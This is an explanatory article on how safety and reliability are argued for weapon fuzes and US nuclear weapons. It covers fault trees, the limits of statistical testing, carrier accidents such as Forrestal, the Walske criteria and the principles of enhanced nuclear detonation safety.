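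Hole conceded that the Pentagon couldn't afford 100 percent reliability in every bomb. He proposed that bombs test themselves before release, so that crews could keep the faulty ones on the aircraft. Dropping 100 bombs with five duds was bad, he argued, but dropping 95 with none was good, because "reliability is measured at the target". This measures reliability among bombs dropped rather than bombs carried, which is the right measure for the troops below. But the aircraft still has to carry the bombs that fail the test, and the test will miss faults that appear only on impact. Reliability among the dropped bombs must also be demonstrated separately. Ninety-five bombs without a dud show a reliability of at least 97.6 percent at 90 percent confidence, and showing 99 percent would take 230 without a dud.

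## Arguing that it will almost never fire by accident

Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a fuze arms by mistake no more than once in a million times. At one trial a minute, day and night, that would take nearly six years. Rough treatment damages fuzes, so the testers might use up three million of them, thirty times as many as the army in the earlier example bought. If one fuze failed, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure. The result would still cover only one hazard, because dropping fuzes onto concrete doesn't test how they behave in a fire.

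Engineers therefore argue for safety from the design. They list the ways the fuze could become unsafe, calculate how likely each is, test the safeguards one at a time and present the argument to a review board. The argument and its evidence make up a safety case.

Testing the safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a fuze has two locks, and each may open wrongly at most once in a thousand times. About 3,000 trials of each lock without a failure are enough to show this with 95 percent confidence. If the locks fail independently, both will open wrongly at most once in a million times, so 6,000 trials replace the three million needed to test the locks together. But the separate trials don't test whether the locks fail independently. To check that directly, testers would have to look for one joint failure in a million, which again takes three million trials.

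### A small fault tree

Engineers usually begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out how each part could fail and what would follow. For a fault tree, they start with one unwanted event and work back to the faults that could cause it. A Boeing manual credits the fault tree method to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962. Boeing then used it on the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile.

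The faults in a tree meet at gates. At an OR gate, any one input is enough to cause the event above it. At an AND gate, all the inputs have to occur. For two independent inputs with probabilities A and B,

AND: P = A × B

OR: P = A + B − A × B

The OR formula subtracts A × B because simple addition double-counts the cases where both faults occur. When A and B are small, this term is tiny, so engineers often leave it out.

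Take an imaginary fuze with two locks, and let the unwanted event be arming before launch. All the figures are invented.

| Event | Causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lock A opens wrongly | It breaks (2 in 10,000) OR a worker assembles it badly (3 in 10,000) | 5 in 10,000 |
| Lock B opens wrongly | It breaks (2 in 10,000) OR a worker assembles it badly (6 in 10,000) | 8 in 10,000 |
| Both locks open wrongly | Lock A opens wrongly AND lock B opens wrongly | 0.4 in a million |
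| The fuze leaves the factory with no locks | A worker omits both (1 in 100,000) AND an inspector misses it (1 in 100) | 0.1 in a million |
| The fuze arms before launch | Both locks open wrongly OR the fuze has no locks | 0.5 in a million |

The total is half the usual limit of one in a million. Keeping the subtracted terms would change it by only about 0.02 percent.

Engineers also use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the unwanted event. This tree has five, each with two faults. The most likely is that workers assemble both locks badly, which accounts for 0.18 in a million, more than a third of the total. These two faults are also the most likely to share a cause, because the same tired worker may have assembled both locks. If a worker who assembles lock A badly also assembles lock B badly one time in ten, the pair has a probability of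 30 in a million, thirty times the limit. Even if the original numbers are wrong, engineers can use the list of cut sets to decide where to look for shared causes.

### Probabilities above 100 percent

Simple addition at an OR gate fails when the inputs are large.

| Inputs to the OR gate | Simple addition | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Two faults at 0.1% each | 0.2% | 0.1999% |
| Two faults at 5% each | 10% | 9.75% |
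| Two faults at 50% each | 100% | 75% |
| Three faults at 50% each | 150% | 87.5% |

Stephen Redington, who wrote the 2024 briefing on proving fuze safety for DEVCOM Armaments Center, used coin tosses to illustrate the problem with simply adding probabilities. Simple addition implies that two people who each toss a coin are certain to get at least one head, and that three people have a 150 percent chance. Redington warned that such a result is nonsense and damages the credibility of the whole analysis. The error is at least a cautious one, because simple addition always overstates the chance of failure. It arises in practice because the Army's review board has analysts assign probabilities of around 100 percent to software faults, which a later section covers.

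Redington gave the correct formula but labelled it "exclusive or", which in logic means that exactly one of two things happens. An analyst who took the label literally would subtract A × B twice and get 50 percent for the two coins instead of 75. That mistake can be dangerous, because if two faults were each certain to occur, the calculated chance of failure would be zero.

Analysts can also deliberately assume a failure probability of 100 percent to avoid studying a complicated part of the design. Suppose an AND gate joins an electronic trigger to a barrier that fails 0.5 times in a million. If the analyst assumes that the trigger always fires wrongly, the result is still 0.5 in a million, which meets the limit, but the claim then depends entirely on the barrier.

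### What the tree is for

According to Redington, the fault tree's primary purpose is to demonstrate that the design has no single-point failure. Suppose the imaginary fuze also had a part that opened both locks if it broke, and engineers put the chance of this at one in ten million. The total would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in a million, still within the limit. Reviewers would still have good reason to reject the design, because nobody could check that estimate. If lock A broke 100 times as often as the engineers thought, about 150 trials would probably reveal it, but revealing the same error for the shared part would take about 300,000.

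Redington wanted the probabilities in the tree to come mainly from conservative engineering judgement, helped by historical documents and a military handbook on electronic parts. He did not want analysts to lower them because a factory had a good production record. In the example, assuming that an excellent factory makes a tenth of the usual assembly errors would cut the total from 0.5 to 0.07 in a million. The fuze would look seven times safer with no change to its design, and the claim would stop being true as soon as the factory trained new workers badly. Lalbahadur had asked fuze engineers to choose between judgement, inspection data, past performance and the handbook in his 2018 quiz, so the right answer was presumably not obvious to all of them.

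Redington also treated very small probabilities as a warning sign. He thought a calculation that depended on probabilities below 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) missed the point of the analysis. A factory making 1,000 fuzes every second would need 32 years to make a trillion. Four locks that each fail once in a thousand times reach that figure if they fail independently, but, as with the switches in series, a shared cause of failure would matter far more.

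The United States has no single standard for drawing up these trees. Redington reported in 2024 that work on a joint procedure was under way. Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed the procedure in August 2026 as still in process, without a final document number or a NATO counterpart. Until it is published, two contractors can reach different totals for the same fuze because they followed different guidance, and a review board has to work out why.

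### Who checks the argument

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each have a board or panel that reviews fuze safety. The Army Fuze Safety Review Board officially dates from 1970, according to *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026). It has a chairman, an executive secretary, seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers. Since 2008 it has opened its reviews to members of the other services' boards. Its approval often influences whether a NATO ally will use a new American fuze.

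The board issues an interim certificate before initial production and a final one before troops receive the fuze. Both are mandatory, but a flowchart in Janow's *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board* shows that the official in charge of a programme can decide to go ahead without a certificate. The board's refusal therefore doesn't necessarily stop the weapon. The board is also not fully independent, because the office that runs it belongs to DEVCOM Armaments Center, part of the Army's own development command. Spreading the votes over seven commands makes it harder for one programme to pressure the board, but everyone involved still works for the same department.

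According to Soto, a member of the Navy's fuze panel, a programme must submit its package 21 days before the review. With the fault tree, it has to explain its assumptions, list the minimal cut sets and supply an independent assessment of the analysis. The panel spends up to six hours on presentations and discussion, then confers for at least two more. If the design breaks a requirement, the programme has to estimate the resulting risk and find an official senior enough to accept it.

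Boards now have less time for some of this work. Ostar-Exel and Picinic cited a Pentagon memo of July 2025 that gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. If a board wanted its papers 21 days before it met, and those days counted towards the 30, it would have nine days left to meet and decide.

### Can anyone know such a small number?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish that software is reliable enough for tasks where a failure kills people. One of their examples was arming nuclear warheads. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

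A designer might try to get round this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority result, but as with the two locks, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they are, and each version fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

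Butler and Finelli also showed why a better result would not have been conclusive. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure. Although experiments can show that versions are not independent, they therefore cannot show that the versions are independent enough.

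Assuming that failures are independent is easier to justify for mechanical locks than for programs. Butler and Finelli accepted this as a reasonable, though unprovable, assumption for physical breakdowns in well-separated hardware, but rejected it for design mistakes. Two locks that respond to different conditions are unlikely to wear out together, but the same engineer may have misjudged how both will be affected when a shell falls off a truck.

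How hard the fuze limit looks to meet depends partly on whether failures are counted per hour or per lifetime. Siebold, Larisch and Häring (2010), in *Safety Assessment of Fuzing Systems Using IEC 61508*, compared the limit with the general civil standard for safety-critical electronics. One failure in a million over ten years is roughly one in 100 billion per hour, which is a hundred times stricter than the civil standard's strictest band. Counted per lifetime, the limit is only ten times stricter than that band. In both cases, they concluded that the fuze needs at least two independent safeguards.

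If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated, meeting the same reliability target would take 1.14 million years of testing for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles a single input a month. A fuze normally has to recognise one launch in its life. At a tenth of a second per test, a computer could put the fuze's logic through three million simulated accidents in three and a half days. But the result would be only as good as the simulated accidents, and nobody knows all the ways people can mishandle a shell.

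*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), a sociologist's study of airliners and nuclear reactors, treats this as the central difficulty. Regulators test jet engines by firing dead birds into them, and experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Small differences between a test and real life hardly affect the conclusion that an engine usually works, but they can undermine a claim that it will run for a billion hours without a disaster.

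Airliners have nevertheless turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and investigating every crash, so that regulators are really relying on the record of earlier, similar aircraft. Concorde, a radically new design, made only about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period. Even if Concorde had never crashed, 50,000 flights would have shown, at 95 percent confidence, only that its crash rate was below about 60 per million flights.

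Armies use some fuzes in the millions and keep them for decades, so an old design can build up a long record of use, as the 737 has. A new design starts with little evidence of how rarely it fails, as Concorde did with its few flights. Barth reports that electronics and software have replaced most of the mechanical parts in today's fuzes, which makes the long record of mechanical fuzes less relevant to them.

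Fuze engineers can reply that they use the number to discipline the design and don't need it to predict accidents. Fowler wrote that the requirement of one in a million "does not drive the design approach" and that judging whether a device meets it is partly subjective. A rule against single-point failures would not be enough on its own, because two independent locks that each open wrongly one time in ten satisfy it and still let one fuze in a hundred arm. Calculating the failure rate exposes this weakness. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, argues for the related discipline of designing systems with so few interacting parts that someone can analyse them accurately. The number is therefore useful for comparing designs and finding weak spots, but it is a poor forecast, and a depot commander should not multiply it by how many shells are in store to predict explosions.

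### Three million shots from Navy guns

For some safety claims, the three million trials do eventually take place in service. Between 1965 and 1969 the US Navy fired about 2,891,000 rounds from its large guns and had six explosions in the barrel, according to Beauregard's chapter *In-bore premature detonation of projectiles in Navy large caliber guns* in *The History of Insensitive Munitions*. That is 2.1 per million, about twice the limit of one in a million that MIL-STD-1316E later set for fuzes functioning in the tube. But nearly three million shots were not enough to show that the true rate exceeded the limit, because at a rate of exactly one in a million, six or more explosions would still happen about 7 percent of the time.

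Finding the cause was more useful than measuring the rate. Many of the Navy's gun experts did not believe that the explosive filling could go off in the barrel by itself. A study group then fired shells with no fuzes and deliberately defective fillings, and destroyed 32 gun barrels. Inspectors found the same kinds of defect in shells already issued to ships. Even a perfect fault tree for the fuze would have missed this cause, because the defects were in the filling. The fuze standard required two independent safety features, but no similar standard covered the filling. Half a century later, NATO was still preparing guidance on whether fillings can withstand being fired from a gun. *O-218 Artillery Projectile Prematures Historical Review* (Baker, 2020) compiled past accidents to support that guidance.

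With mortars, the crews' habits mattered more. McPartland and Pick (1972), in *In-Bore Premature Malfunction Investigations of the 81mm High Explosive Mortar Cartridges*, examined 17 explosions in mortar tubes for the US Army. They attributed five to crews who dropped a second round into the tube while a misfired one was still inside. They concluded that the most common cause was probably crews removing the fuzes' safety wires early and then carrying the rounds around, which could arm the fuzes. A designer who counts the wire as a safeguard has to know how long crews leave it in place.

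### Oriskany and Forrestal

On 26 October 1966 a magnesium parachute flare ignited aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany. A sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of over the side. The fire spread through five decks and killed 44 people, according to Soto. A fault tree for accidental ignition would end with the first burning flare, so it would not include the sailor throwing that flare in with the others.

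Nine months later, on 29 July 1967, a Zuni rocket fired by accident from an aircraft parked on the deck of USS Forrestal. It hit another aircraft and started a fuel fire. According to In Compliance Magazine, the carrier also had 26-year-old 1,000-pound bombs aboard, and the captain, who knew they were dangerous, had ordered his crew to use them up that day. A 1,000-pound bomb exploded 90 seconds after the fire began, and others followed. The disaster killed 134 people and injured 161.

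The rocket had two safeguards that depended on the crew. One was an electrical connector that crews were supposed to leave unplugged until "just before takeoff", which most people took to mean on the catapult, with the rocket pointing out to sea. The other was a pin that blocked the firing current until seconds before launch. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes how Forrestal's deck crew took unofficial shortcuts with these safeguards to save time. Soto wrote that two teams had each bypassed one safeguard, believing the other would still work.

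If an analyst had assumed that each safeguard would be missing one time in a thousand, multiplying would have given a one-in-a-million chance that both were missing. But if one team routinely plugs in the connector early, that chance rises to one in a thousand, and if the other team also routinely pulls the pin early, it approaches one. The two decisions weren't independent either. Both teams were under the same pressure to launch aircraft quickly, and each felt free to skip its own precaution because the other existed.

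The Navy's original investigators blamed the Forrestal fire on poor and outdated documentation "evident at all levels of command", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-6*. The Naval Safety Command's *TDNH USS Forrestal Fire 29JUL67* instead warns today's sailors that individuals who don't follow procedures can defeat a robust system of controls. The investigators' explanation is more useful to a safety analyst. If a whole deck crew takes a short cut to keep up with the launch schedule, the short cut is a normal condition of use, and the analyst should give it a high probability.

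A third accident followed on 14 January 1969, when exhaust from an engine starter heated Zuni rockets on the carrier USS Enterprise until a warhead exploded. The fire killed 28 people and involved the same type of rocket as the Forrestal fire. Because the cause was different, keeping every pin and connector in place would not have prevented the Enterprise fire.

After the Forrestal fire, the Navy ordered two investigations, one into the fire itself and one into the safety of carrier operations throughout the fleet (Stewart, 2004, *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy*). Soto credited the three accidents with the start of a comprehensive ordnance safety programme. The programme included munitions that react less violently to fire and bullets, checks on the effects of radio energy, environmental tests, and design standards for fuzes and rocket ignition. But the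 accidents can't have created all of these. By Janow's account, the Navy issued the first version of MIL-STD-1316, a fuze design standard, on 16 June 1967, six weeks before the Forrestal fire, and the main standard for fuze tests dates from 1951. The first MIL-STD-1316 would not have prevented the fire, because the accident began with a Zuni's rocket motor rather than a fuze.

In the late 1980s the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board added expert panels, one for fuzes and ignition systems and another for software. The fuze panel asks each programme to describe every environment the device will encounter during its life and how users interact with the arming process. Reviewers can then ask about shortcuts, but only if someone tells them what crews really do.

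### Signs of a weak safety case

A reviewer can spot many weak arguments without recalculating the tree:

- The programme relies on approval of an older fuze. The Navy's panel demands a justification for every claim "by similarity". Janow complained that some contractors and officials had told customers that a certified fuze would automatically be certified for a new use.
- The estimates only ever go down. Redington let analysts start with cautious figures and reduce them later, with reasons, if necessary. If every revision lowers the total and it ends just below the limit, the analysts may have worked backwards from the answer.
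- The manufacturer won't explain part of the design. Boards need to know exactly how a fuze works, or as Redington put it, "no secret sauce".
- People appear in the tree only as inspectors who catch mistakes. Workers also install the wrong part, skip steps and mislabel things, and inspection can do damage of its own. Redington recalled certified components that failed because someone had marked them "pass".
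- The case for independence consists of counting parts. Two locks from the same production line, or two pins that the same hurried crew removes, need a specific argument about what could defeat both.
- Each team assumes that another has covered the gap between them. The fuze designers may take the filling to be safe, while the people who fill the shells expect any premature explosion to come from the fuze.
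- Nobody has watched crews use the weapon. A written procedure is evidence of what they should do, and ammunition that comes back from the field with its safety wires missing is better evidence of what they actually do.

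## Nuclear weapons: "always" and "never"

The United States often requires its nuclear weapons to work at least nine times in ten. It also requires that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion during a weapon's normal life be no more than one in a billion. Designers call these two demands "always" and "never". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear weapons, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. No design can meet both demands literally, because any device that can block an accidental explosion can also block an intended one.

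### From removable cores to sealed weapons

Early bombs largely avoided the conflict because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule, which they put into the bomb shortly before use, usually in flight. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents. In several, a bomb's conventional explosive went off with no capsule inside, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

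The capsules exposed workers to more radiation, were hard to keep track of, and were risky to insert in mid-air. Nobody could insert one into a missile warhead in flight. In the late 1950s designers therefore moved to sealed weapons, which contain their nuclear material from manufacture onwards. These needed less maintenance and could be kept ready for immediate use, but only switches and similar devices now prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. If capsules had been inside the bombs in, say, one accident out of a thousand, the switches would have had to become a thousand times less likely to fail to keep the risk the same.

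During those years Sandia's engineers wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would close only when it sensed a real flight. According to Weaver, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability. The Army was right that any switch added in series reduces reliability, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the switch fails. If a warhead works 90 percent of the time and the new switch fails to close once in a thousand flights, reliability falls only to 89.91 percent, and one extra missile per thousand would make up for this. A switch that failed once in ten flights would cut reliability to 81 percent, which would be a good reason to refuse it. Engineers could measure the switch's failure rate without exploding anything.

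### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two sealed nuclear bombs aboard. Neither bomb exploded. One fell freely and broke apart on the ground, and the other came down by parachute with little damage.

Weaver recounts a 1969 review of the accident by Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer. The bomb that came down by parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a single low-voltage switch in its "safe" position. Jones did not trust that switch much, because shorted wires or human error had left the same switch out of that position in other weapons carried on aircraft.

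If an analyst had expected each of the four mechanisms to fail in one accident out of a hundred, multiplying the probabilities would have given one chance in 100 million of a nuclear explosion. After three mechanisms had failed in the fall, the chance would have been one in a hundred.

Bad luck was only part of the reason. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that an accidental drop creates essentially the same conditions as an intended one, so a feature that unlocks when it senses a fall will probably unlock in both cases. In the decision rule for firing, a fall has an evidence ratio close to one, which makes it very weak evidence that anyone wants an explosion.

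Later accidents exposed other gaps. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated, according to Wolfgang. Bombers crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Both crashes scattered radioactive material widely, but neither caused a nuclear explosion. The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert.

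### The Walske criteria

Within three months of that crash, Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, had set the limits that still apply. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints his wording from March and April 1968.

| Situation | Maximum probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000,000 of a premature nuclear detonation | Weapon lifetime |
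| Abnormal environment, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000 of a premature nuclear detonation | Exposure or accident |
| The conventional explosive detonates, starting at any one point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | Such detonation |

The pre-arm signal is one that a weapon must receive before it can arm. For missiles, Walske equated it with launch.

The last row defines "one-point safety". A nuclear weapon works only if its conventional explosive detonates symmetrically, whereas a crash or a bullet would most likely set the explosive off at one point. Walske required the nuclear design itself to meet this limit, without an added safety device. At Palomares, the conventional explosive in two bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, as required. But two successes are almost no evidence for a failure rate as low as one in a million.

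Before 1968, officials often did not know what their safety figures referred to. According to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. A figure might cover one weapon or all of them, over a year or over a weapon's lifetime. Suppose 10,000 weapons are each in service for 20 years, one in a thousand has an accident in that time, and one accident in a million causes a nuclear explosion. All the figures in the next table then describe the same risk.

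| What the figure counts | Probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| One accident | 1 in 1 million |
| One weapon over its life | 1 in 1 billion |
| One weapon in one year | 1 in 20 billion |
| All weapons in one year | 1 in 2 million |
| All weapons over 20 years | 1 in 100,000 |

An official who asked for "one in a million" and meant per accident could have received a weapon that met that figure only over its whole lifetime. In this example, that weapon would explode in one accident out of a thousand.

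Walske's accident limit applies to the probability that a weapon detonates once an accident has happened, as Elise Rowan pointed out in her chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015). Ending the airborne alert made the country safer by making accidents less likely, but it did not bring any weapon closer to meeting the limit.

A rough calculation shows how strict the criteria are. The United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons and had 32 accidents with them. If each accident involved two weapons, and every weapon barely met Walske's first two limits, the expected number of accidental nuclear explosions would be about 0.00013, split about evenly between accidents and normal life. Under the limits in the 1957 study, the expected number would be about a thousand times as high.

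The 1968 limits covered only component malfunctions that occurred without an arming signal. They excluded cases where a crew sent the signal by mistake, although the 1957 study had expected people to cause most premature explosions. Rowan reported that the weapons laboratories include human error in manufacture, assembly and testing in their calculations, but might not include human error for weapons deployed with the armed forces.

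The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) keeps all three of Walske's numerical limits for new and refurbished weapons. It drops his reference to component malfunctions, so the limits could also apply to other causes. The order cautions that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) adds four standards without numerical limits. One of them now covers unauthorised access by digital as well as physical means.

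### Why a burned weapon may be a dud

Walske's definitions also distinguish normal environments from abnormal ones. A weapon should survive a normal environment, such as the jolt of a container dropped from two inches, with its reliability intact. It need not remain fully reliable in an abnormal environment, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship. The Department of Defense's handbook requires high reliability only under the normal conditions of wartime use, but it requires safety in both normal and abnormal environments.

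Nobody plans to use a bomb that has just been through a plane crash, so a dud is the best possible result. A designer can therefore let an accident ruin the weapon, or even ensure that it does, without reducing the reliability that the armed forces asked for.

The two demands still conflict at the boundary between normal and abnormal conditions. A part designed to fail in heat has to survive the hottest day in storage but fail early in a fire. A part that fails too easily will produce duds after rough but normal treatment, while one that is too tough will not protect anyone in an accident.

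### Four principles

For years engineers had assumed that accidents would disable weapons. When Sandia's new safety department began testing that assumption in the late 1960s, it found that fire could make damaged components behave unpredictably and sometimes dangerously. According to Weaver, the department filled a "burned board room" with charred circuit boards to persuade managers and visiting officials. Sandia then developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which the handbook sums up in four principles.

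*Isolation* means that a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the components needed for a nuclear detonation. The barrier must still open so that the weapon can work when authorised. *Incompatibility* means that it opens only in response to special signals that lightning, static electricity or a damaged power supply would be extremely unlikely to reproduce. One signal has to come from a person, and another reflects the weapon's proper flight path. The human signal corrects the weakness that Goldsboro exposed, because a falling bomb can't supply it.

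A bad enough fire or crash will destroy any barrier. *Inoperability* means that a part the weapon needs in order to detonate will fail first, leaving a dud. *Independence* means that the weapon has more than one safeguard, and a flaw in one should leave the others working.

Donnell argued that a weapon built this way should be safe whether or not its designers foresaw the accident. That is a great advantage over protecting it against a list of accidents, since no such list included the Indiana fire. But the designers still have to show that in every kind of accident the weapon becomes a dud before the barrier fails, even when heat, impact and stray electricity combine in an unexpected order.

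### Do two safeguards at one in a thousand make one in a million?

Sandia's designers treat a warhead's safeguards much like the two fuze locks in the earlier example. To reach a failure rate of one in a million, they combine two independent subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand times. A third would give one in a billion. Wolfgang wrote that confirming a one-in-a-million rate for a single device would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would make for the weapons. That is an underestimate, since the earlier calculation gave three million trials.

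Weaver acknowledged that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. Rowan added that some links between components may show up only in a severe accident.

The calculation can go wrong even if neither subsystem has any effect on the other. Suppose that 99 accidents in 100 are mild, and that in these each subsystem fails once in 10,000 times. In the remaining severe accidents, each fails 9 percent of the time. Averaged over all accidents, each subsystem still fails once in a thousand times. But the probability that both fail is

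0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² ≈ 0.000081

or 81 in a million. Within any one accident the failures are independent, yet the result is 81 times the limit, because nearly all the double failures happen in the few severe accidents. If the first subsystem has failed, the accident was probably severe, and the second then fails about 8 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

If inoperability makes the weapon a dud in all but one in a thousand of the severe accidents that defeat both subsystems, the total falls to about 0.09 in a million, well within the limit. The claim of one in a million is much more believable for the four principles together than for two safeguards alone, but it then depends heavily on how reliably the weapon becomes inoperable in the worst accidents, which are also the hardest to test.

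The Department of Energy's rules for work on nuclear explosives handle this problem better than simple multiplication does. They require one measure that will interrupt every credible route to an accidental detonation, and a second, independent measure that will do so "given the first measure fails". Analysts must therefore assess how the second measure performs in the kinds of accident that defeat the first.

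In a 1990 report to the House Armed Services Committee, an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found "nothing magic" about one in a million or one in a billion. The panel considered it physically impossible to confirm such figures for all contingencies, and recommended finding the largest sources of risk and designing them out.

### "Always" without explosive tests

The Department of Defense's handbook defines a nuclear weapon's reliability as the probability that it will perform according to its design intent or military requirements. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, uses a broader measure that covers the warhead and its delivery system together. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes this measure as the probability that the warhead will detonate at its intended point under the conditions of the mission, excluding enemy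 action. A working warhead on a missile that falls into the sea counts as a failure by this measure, but not necessarily by one that covers only the warhead.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, an account of a talk by the former Sandia director Jill Hruby, puts the usual reliability requirement at 0.9 or above. At 0.9, a weapon that should "always" work may fail one time in ten. The limit on the probability of an accidental explosion during a weapon's normal life is 100 million times stricter.

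For decades, the main evidence that nuclear weapons would work came from test explosions. Since the United States stopped these tests in the 1990s, the laboratories have tested the non-nuclear parts and assessed the nuclear part by other means. Each year Sandia takes about 13 weapons of each type, removes the part that makes a nuclear explosion possible and tests the rest. The aim, which Hruby called the "90-10-2" rule, is to have 90 percent confidence of finding, within two years, any defect that affects 10 percent of the weapons.

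The formula for random samples supports her claim. Two years of testing cover 26 weapons, and if a defect affects one weapon in ten, the chance that at least one of the 26 has it is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or 94 percent. The chance falls to 23 percent for a defect that affects one weapon in a hundred, and to 2.6 percent for one in a thousand. The programme is well suited to a reliability requirement of 0.9, but would probably miss a rare flaw in a safety device for many years. The tests must also be able to reveal the defect when a defective weapon is in the sample.

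According to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), designers treat the nuclear part of the weapon as 100 percent reliable, a figure they spell out as "O-N-E". The whole allowance for failure therefore goes to the rest of the weapon and its missile or aircraft.

That seems overconfident, but an ordinary percentage could mislead too. If a fuze is 98 percent reliable, about two in a hundred will fail, and the user can launch a few extra weapons. A 2 percent doubt about a nuclear design may instead mean a 2 percent chance that every warhead of that type fails, in which case extra warheads of the same type wouldn't help.

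The laboratories judge whether a nuclear design will work by comparing its margin with their uncertainty. Suppose one stage has to deliver at least 100 units of energy to set off the next, and designers expect 130, give or take 10. The margin is then three times the uncertainty. If a modification raised the uncertainty to 20 without changing the expected energy, the ratio would fall to 1.5. On a bell curve, the chance of falling short would rise from about 0.1 percent to 7 percent. Some workshop participants thought that a warhead either had enough margin or did not, while others thought that extra margin was worth having even when a warhead already had enough.

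The laboratories must rely on data from past nuclear tests to conclude that a warhead will work, but somebody has to judge how well those data apply to an old or altered warhead. Each laboratory director sends an annual assessment to the Secretary of Energy, who must pass it to the President unrevised. Hruby received about 100 hours of briefings before writing hers.

### Half the stockpile by 1990

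Sandia developed the new safety system in 1972, and the first weapon to use it entered service in 1977. At the start of 1990, almost 22 years after Walske's letter, only 52 percent of US nuclear weapons had the system, and the rest did not meet his criteria.

The weapons programme had spent most of its money on new weapons and waited for the old ones to be retired. An earlier government review had found it "distressing" that officials knew in 1973 how to improve the stockpile's safety but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The SRAM-A, an older missile, stayed aboard bombers on alert until June 1990, although people had raised concerns about its safety since 1974. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, might have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion.

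Drell's panel also found that some weapons were less safe than their designers had believed. Faster computers had recently allowed the laboratories to model accidents in three dimensions instead of two, and the new results raised the estimated risk of a nuclear explosion for some warheads. Those warheads had not changed, so the earlier estimates had been too low all along. The panel wanted teams of independent experts to challenge every design, and the burden of proof to fall on those who called a weapon safe. It recommended the new safety system for every weapon in the stockpile.

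Some of its other proposals would have had larger drawbacks than a slight loss of reliability. An "insensitive" explosive is much harder to set off by accident than the conventional kind, but has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the designers of the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, had chosen the conventional explosive. With the safer one, the Navy would have had to accept a smaller explosion, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Removing one of eight warheads reduces a missile's payload by 12.5 percent, over a hundred times the 0.1 percent loss from the extra switch in the earlier example.

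### Would more safety make the weapons less reliable?

By the December 2012 workshop, every US nuclear weapon had the enhanced safety system, and most participants were not very worried about accidents. They disagreed about whether the laboratories should go further and change the nuclear part itself.

Mello (1995) had already argued against this in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. He believed replacing warheads with safer designs would lower reliability because nobody could test the new ones. He also calculated that such upgrades would save far fewer lives per dollar than other government safety programmes. He wanted an optimum level of safety rather than a maximum. Retiring old weapons and handling the others differently had removed most of the dangers that Drell's panel identified. Mello reported that Drell himself now thought changes to the nuclear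 components unwarranted.

Several workshop participants disagreed. They thought designers could make some modifications with confidence without another nuclear test, because the laboratories had learned a great deal about how the weapons work and had data from past tests of similar safety changes. Other participants considered the more ambitious plans unwise.

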